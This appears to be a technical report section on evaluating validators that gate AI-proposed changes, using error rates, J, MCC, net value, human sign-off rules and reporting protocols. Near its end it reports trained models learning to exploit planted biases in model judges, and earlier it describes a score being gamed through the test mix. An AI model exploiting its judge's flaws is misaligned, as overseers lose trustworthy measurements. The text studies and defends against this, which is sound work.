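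Those figures apply the cap to error rates measured on the benchmark itself, and a limit is harder to keep on new cases. Brom and Weigang (2026, *Confidence Is Not a Promise*) studied models that choose from a list of options and report their confidence. A gate acts on confident answers and sends the rest to a person, and its owner sets a target for the share of automatic answers that are right. When the gate used the lowest confidence threshold that met the target on a labelled sample, its accuracy fell short of the target in 147 of 190 evaluations. The search for a threshold stops as soon as the measured accuracy reaches the target, so the true accuracy is about as likely to be below the target as above it.

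A more careful method met the target in all 190. It starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it only while a statistical test supports the target. But this protects only against sampling error. For one model, a threshold calibrated in English met a 95% accuracy target in just 8 of 51 other language settings. An owner should therefore require the upper confidence bound on the error rate to stay below a cap, with errors measured on cases like those the loop will handle.

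### The harm ratio hidden in J

Maximising J seems to avoid any judgement about harm, but it implies one. Let g be the value of a good change and h the harm of a bad one. The expected net value per candidate is

θ(1 − FRR)g − (1 − θ)FAR × h

If h/g equals θ/(1 − θ), this simplifies to θ × g × J. Smits (2010) shows in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that maximising J amounts to choosing this harm ratio. That gives the 19-to-1 weighting described earlier at a base rate of 5%, 4 to 1 at 20%, and 99 to 1 at 1%. Maximising J therefore gives each bad change less weight when the system proposes more of them, even though each one is no less harmful.

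Smits considers J reasonable for screening in a population where the disease is rare, since a positive result only leads to a visit to a doctor. The screen from the previous section is similar, because B still checks whatever it accepts.

J also suits a validator that compares the success rates of two versions. In simulations by Collot and colleagues, labelling more than 1,000 to 2,000 examples hardly improved the choice of judge, but choosing by J instead of accuracy still helped. They assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it compares, which was not true for the biology questions described earlier. They also advise inspecting the full table of outcomes.

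### Expected net value

If accepting a good candidate gains g and accepting a bad one loses h, validator A's net gain over 10,000 candidates is 200g − 95h and B's is 450g − 475h. B is better when 380h is less than 250g, or when h is below about 0.66g.

The owner should also compare both with having no validator, as Van Calster and colleagues recommend for medical tests. Accepting everything yields 500g − 9,500h, and rejecting everything yields zero. The table gives the range of h in which each choice is best, first with no repair after release and then with monitoring and rollback that remove 80% of the harm.

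| Best choice | No harm removed | 80% of harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | below 0.006g | below 0.03g |
| Validator B | 0.006g to 0.66g | 0.03g to 3.3g |
| Validator A | 0.66g to 2.1g | 3.3g to 10.5g |
| Reject everything | above 2.1g | above 10.5g |

Good monitoring therefore favours the more lenient validator, provided that monitoring removes the same share of harm whichever validator the loop uses. If the bad changes that get past A are subtler, monitoring will catch a smaller share of them.

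The cost of checking can reverse the ranking of validators A and B. Suppose a good change is worth $1,000, a bad one does $1,000 of harm, and rollback removes 80% of that harm. Before checking costs, A is worth $181,000 and B $355,000. If 10,000 checks cost $1 each with A and $20 each with B, the totals fall to $171,000 and $155,000, so A is the better choice.

Delay can have the same effect. Suppose both checks cost $1, and each proposal costs $4 and takes ten minutes, as in the previous section. If A takes 20 minutes per verdict and the loop waits for each one, the loop earns $13.10 per round with A, or $26.20 an hour. With B, the loop earns $30.50 per round, so it earns more per hour than with A only if B takes less than about an hour per verdict. If B took 90 minutes per verdict, the loop would earn $18.30 an hour.

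The base rate matters too. In general, B beats A when

h/g < 12.5 × θ/(1 − θ)

where 12.5 is the difference between their acceptance rates for good changes (0.50) divided by the difference for bad ones (0.04). If the base rate falls to 1%, the limit drops from 0.66g to 0.13g. With the same dollar values and rollback, and before any costs, A would then earn $20,200 from 10,000 candidates and B would lose $9,000. A loop whose improvements become rarer may therefore have to switch from B to A.

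The same reasoning applies to Wu and colleagues' integration program, where the error-budgeted tests are better than the loosest rule only if one point of performance is worth more than about 1,400 comparisons. With the stricter tolerance for the integrals, the loosest rule was better however many comparisons a point was worth.

In an expected value, many small gains can also mask a rare disaster. One change that does $1 million of harm counts the same as 1,000 changes that do $1,000 each, even if only the first would ruin the owner.

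### When can a change go live without a person?

Wang and Qi propose a rule for approving changes without human sign-off. It has two basic conditions, and they recommend a third where false accepts are costly:

1. The platform has measured the validator's agreement with a reference check, and the MCC is at or above a set minimum.
2. The platform has kept the old version, so undoing the change only means writing it back.
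3. The upper confidence bound on the FAR is below a set limit.

If the validator has not been measured, the platform refuses the change and records what is missing, so that a person can see which changes are waiting and why. The loop needs both a strong validator and a stored copy of the old version. Without the copy, a newly written undo would have to pass the same validator that approved the mistake. The loop could use the copy to reverse mistakes, but if the validator were weak, it would keep installing and removing changes without improving.

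On their platform, changes to prompts, tool definitions and skills may go live automatically. A person must approve changes to a model's weights, even though the platform keeps the old weights, because the validator for these changes is a model judge that could fail without any error message.

The weak point is the minimum MCC. Wang and Qi suggest setting it in four steps:

1. Decide how much loss from a wrong choice is tolerable.
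2. Collect candidate versions that differ by more than the measurement noise.
3. Measure how the loss rises as the MCC falls, and take the lowest MCC at which the upper confidence bound on the loss is still tolerable.
4. Repeat this whenever the number of runs per version changes.

The data from the airline and retail experiments fail at the second step because the candidates in both were too similar. A minimum MCC would not transfer between settings, since the MCC at which losses began to rise varied between 0.41 and 0.56 with the number of runs. One likely reason is that the MCC describes verdicts on single conversations, whereas the decision about a change depends on the average of many verdicts.

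Uncertainty about the MCC adds to the problem, because its confidence interval for the airline judge included that whole range. The upper bound on the judge's FAR was also far above a limit such as 5%. Applied strictly, the rule would send a person every change this judge approved.

A validator can also fall below the minimum MCC because the proposals got worse. If the base rate falls to 1%, B's MCC drops from 0.64 to 0.36 even though its error rates are unchanged. Separate limits on the FAR and FRR avoid this and also exclude a validator that always gives the same answer. With them, a minimum MCC adds little. The requirements to measure the validator, keep the old version and refuse when either is missing are the more reliable part of the rule, because they do not rely on a number that must hold in other settings. Wang and Qi based the rule on experience with a single platform and tested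 it only on prompt changes.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for validators that supply training rewards.

| Theme | What to report |
|---|---|
| Validator | Version and settings, including how it extracts answers; share of cases it can judge; how much it judges at once; limit on output length; separately, the grader for the final evaluation |
| Validator errors | FAR and FRR, or J with an interval, on the model's own answers at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; results of deliberate attacks on model judges; share of invalid responses |
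| Training | A trusted score beside the reward; final and best versions; success with one attempt and with several; variation between runs; no reliance on the variety of outputs (entropy) as a sign of health |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; control runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; tests newer than the model's training data, with a check for leaked questions; results by problem and category |
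| Rewards without an answer key | Share of correct rewards, as well as share of correct labels |
| Data and release | Audited reference answers; examples copied from other models filtered by true success; published verdicts and code |

Each item responds to a problem in the studies they reviewed. Changing only how answers are extracted can shift a mathematics score by up to 10 points. In one study of models that graded themselves, average accuracy stayed level or rose, but results by problem would show that the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

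When there is no answer key, a model's most common answer can serve as one. Even if that answer is wrong, most rewards can be right, because other wrong answers rarely match it and so correctly receive no reward. In one experiment, only 37% of the keys were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

The protocol is designed for training, so it leaves out the base rate of proposed changes, regressions after release, and delay. A report card for any of the three jobs can start with the validator's version and settings, the reference check, both error rates with intervals, the number of separate tasks used to estimate them, and the share of cases without a verdict. The remaining lines depend on the job.

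| | Training reward | Picking the best | Approving releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | The model's own answers, early and late in training | Many candidates per task, especially the top-scoring ones | Proposed changes, each compared with the incumbent |
| Main result | J, and errors the model can learn to trigger | Success on fresh tasks at the number of candidates in use | Base rate, precision and upper bound on the FAR |
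| Regression | Problems solved before training but not after | Tasks where the first attempt was right and the chosen one is wrong | Regression rate beside the noise floor; success of a test rollback |
| Cost | Extra computing per training step | Checking cost compared with the cost of more candidates | Cost per good change kept, with review time |
| Delay | Verdicts per hour compared with answers per hour | Time until the system submits an answer | Time to verdict, including the queue |
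| Warning sign | The reward rises while a trusted score falls | Success falls as candidates are added | The measured gain disappears on fresh tasks |

The running example gives B's error rates, precision and cost for a release card, but not its regression rate or time to verdict. If an owner extended Wang and Qi's treatment of unmeasured validators to the whole card, they would not let B approve changes alone until someone had measured both.

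### If the weights are guesses

Owners can rarely state g and h precisely, but a range is often enough. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps doctors choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. Clinicians from different countries disagreed about how many unnecessary extensive operations were acceptable for each necessary one, with answers ranging from 1.5 to 19.

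In data on 894 women, using the model was better across this whole range than operating extensively on everyone or on no one, so the clinicians didn't have to agree on a number. At a ratio of nine to one, net benefit is the share of patients correctly selected for extensive surgery minus one ninth of the share wrongly selected. The model's net benefit was 0.44, slightly higher than the 0.43 for operating extensively on everyone.

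In the running example without rollback, B is the right choice if the owner believes that h lies between 0.1g and 0.5g. A range of 0.3g to 1.5g includes the break-even point, so the choice depends on the owner's guess at h. Choosing A when h is 0.3g forgoes 136g, while choosing B when h is 1.5g forgoes 320g. A cautious owner would pick A or try to estimate h better. Knowing which error is more important to avoid isn't always enough, contrary to what Smits argues. Here, knowing only that h is less than g does not settle the choice between A and B.

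The choice may be easier if a person reviews every change the validator rejects and recovers the good ones. A stricter validator then requires more reviews but doesn't lose improvements. Brom and Weigang divide the number of extra reviews by the number of errors avoided. A rejects 630 more changes than B and accepts 380 fewer bad ones, so it requires about 1.7 extra reviews per avoided error. A is therefore worthwhile if avoiding a bad change is worth more than 1.7 reviews.

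Some harms should not be traded off against benefits. An owner can first set hard limits, for example that no accepted change may break a protected safety case, and then choose the validator with the highest net value among those that meet the limits.

### If the combined score becomes a target

A team that has to raise a single score may do so without improving the validator. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that B accepts 1% of obviously bad changes and 41% of subtly bad ones. If the share of the test set's bad changes that are subtle falls from 10% to 1%, B's measured FAR falls from 5% to 1.4%. The calculated harm drops from 475h to 133h, even though B has not changed. Publishing the components, with an error rate for each type of fault, would make this visible.

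*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes a system with several cheap validators and one expensive reference check. Each validator accepts outputs above one threshold, rejects those below another and sends the rest to the reference. The system chooses a validator using a score that combines accuracy and cost, but it keeps separate targets for the false acceptance rate (FAR) and the false rejection rate (FRR). Because the reference checks only the outputs between the thresholds, an audit also needs cases that the validator judged with confidence.

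The system also sends a small random share of the clear acceptances and rejections to the reference. Without these checks, bad outputs could keep passing a threshold that was too lenient, unnoticed. To correct for the uneven sampling, the system weights each audited case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a case with a 5% chance counts as 20 cases. The system uses the reference's labels to adjust its thresholds, so an independent audit would need a further random sample that affects neither the thresholds nor the score.

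Some evidence suggests that a separate auditor can catch problems that a score misses. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with eight biases planted in model judges. The trained models learned to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps, and an auditing agent that did not see the judge flagged all six runs.
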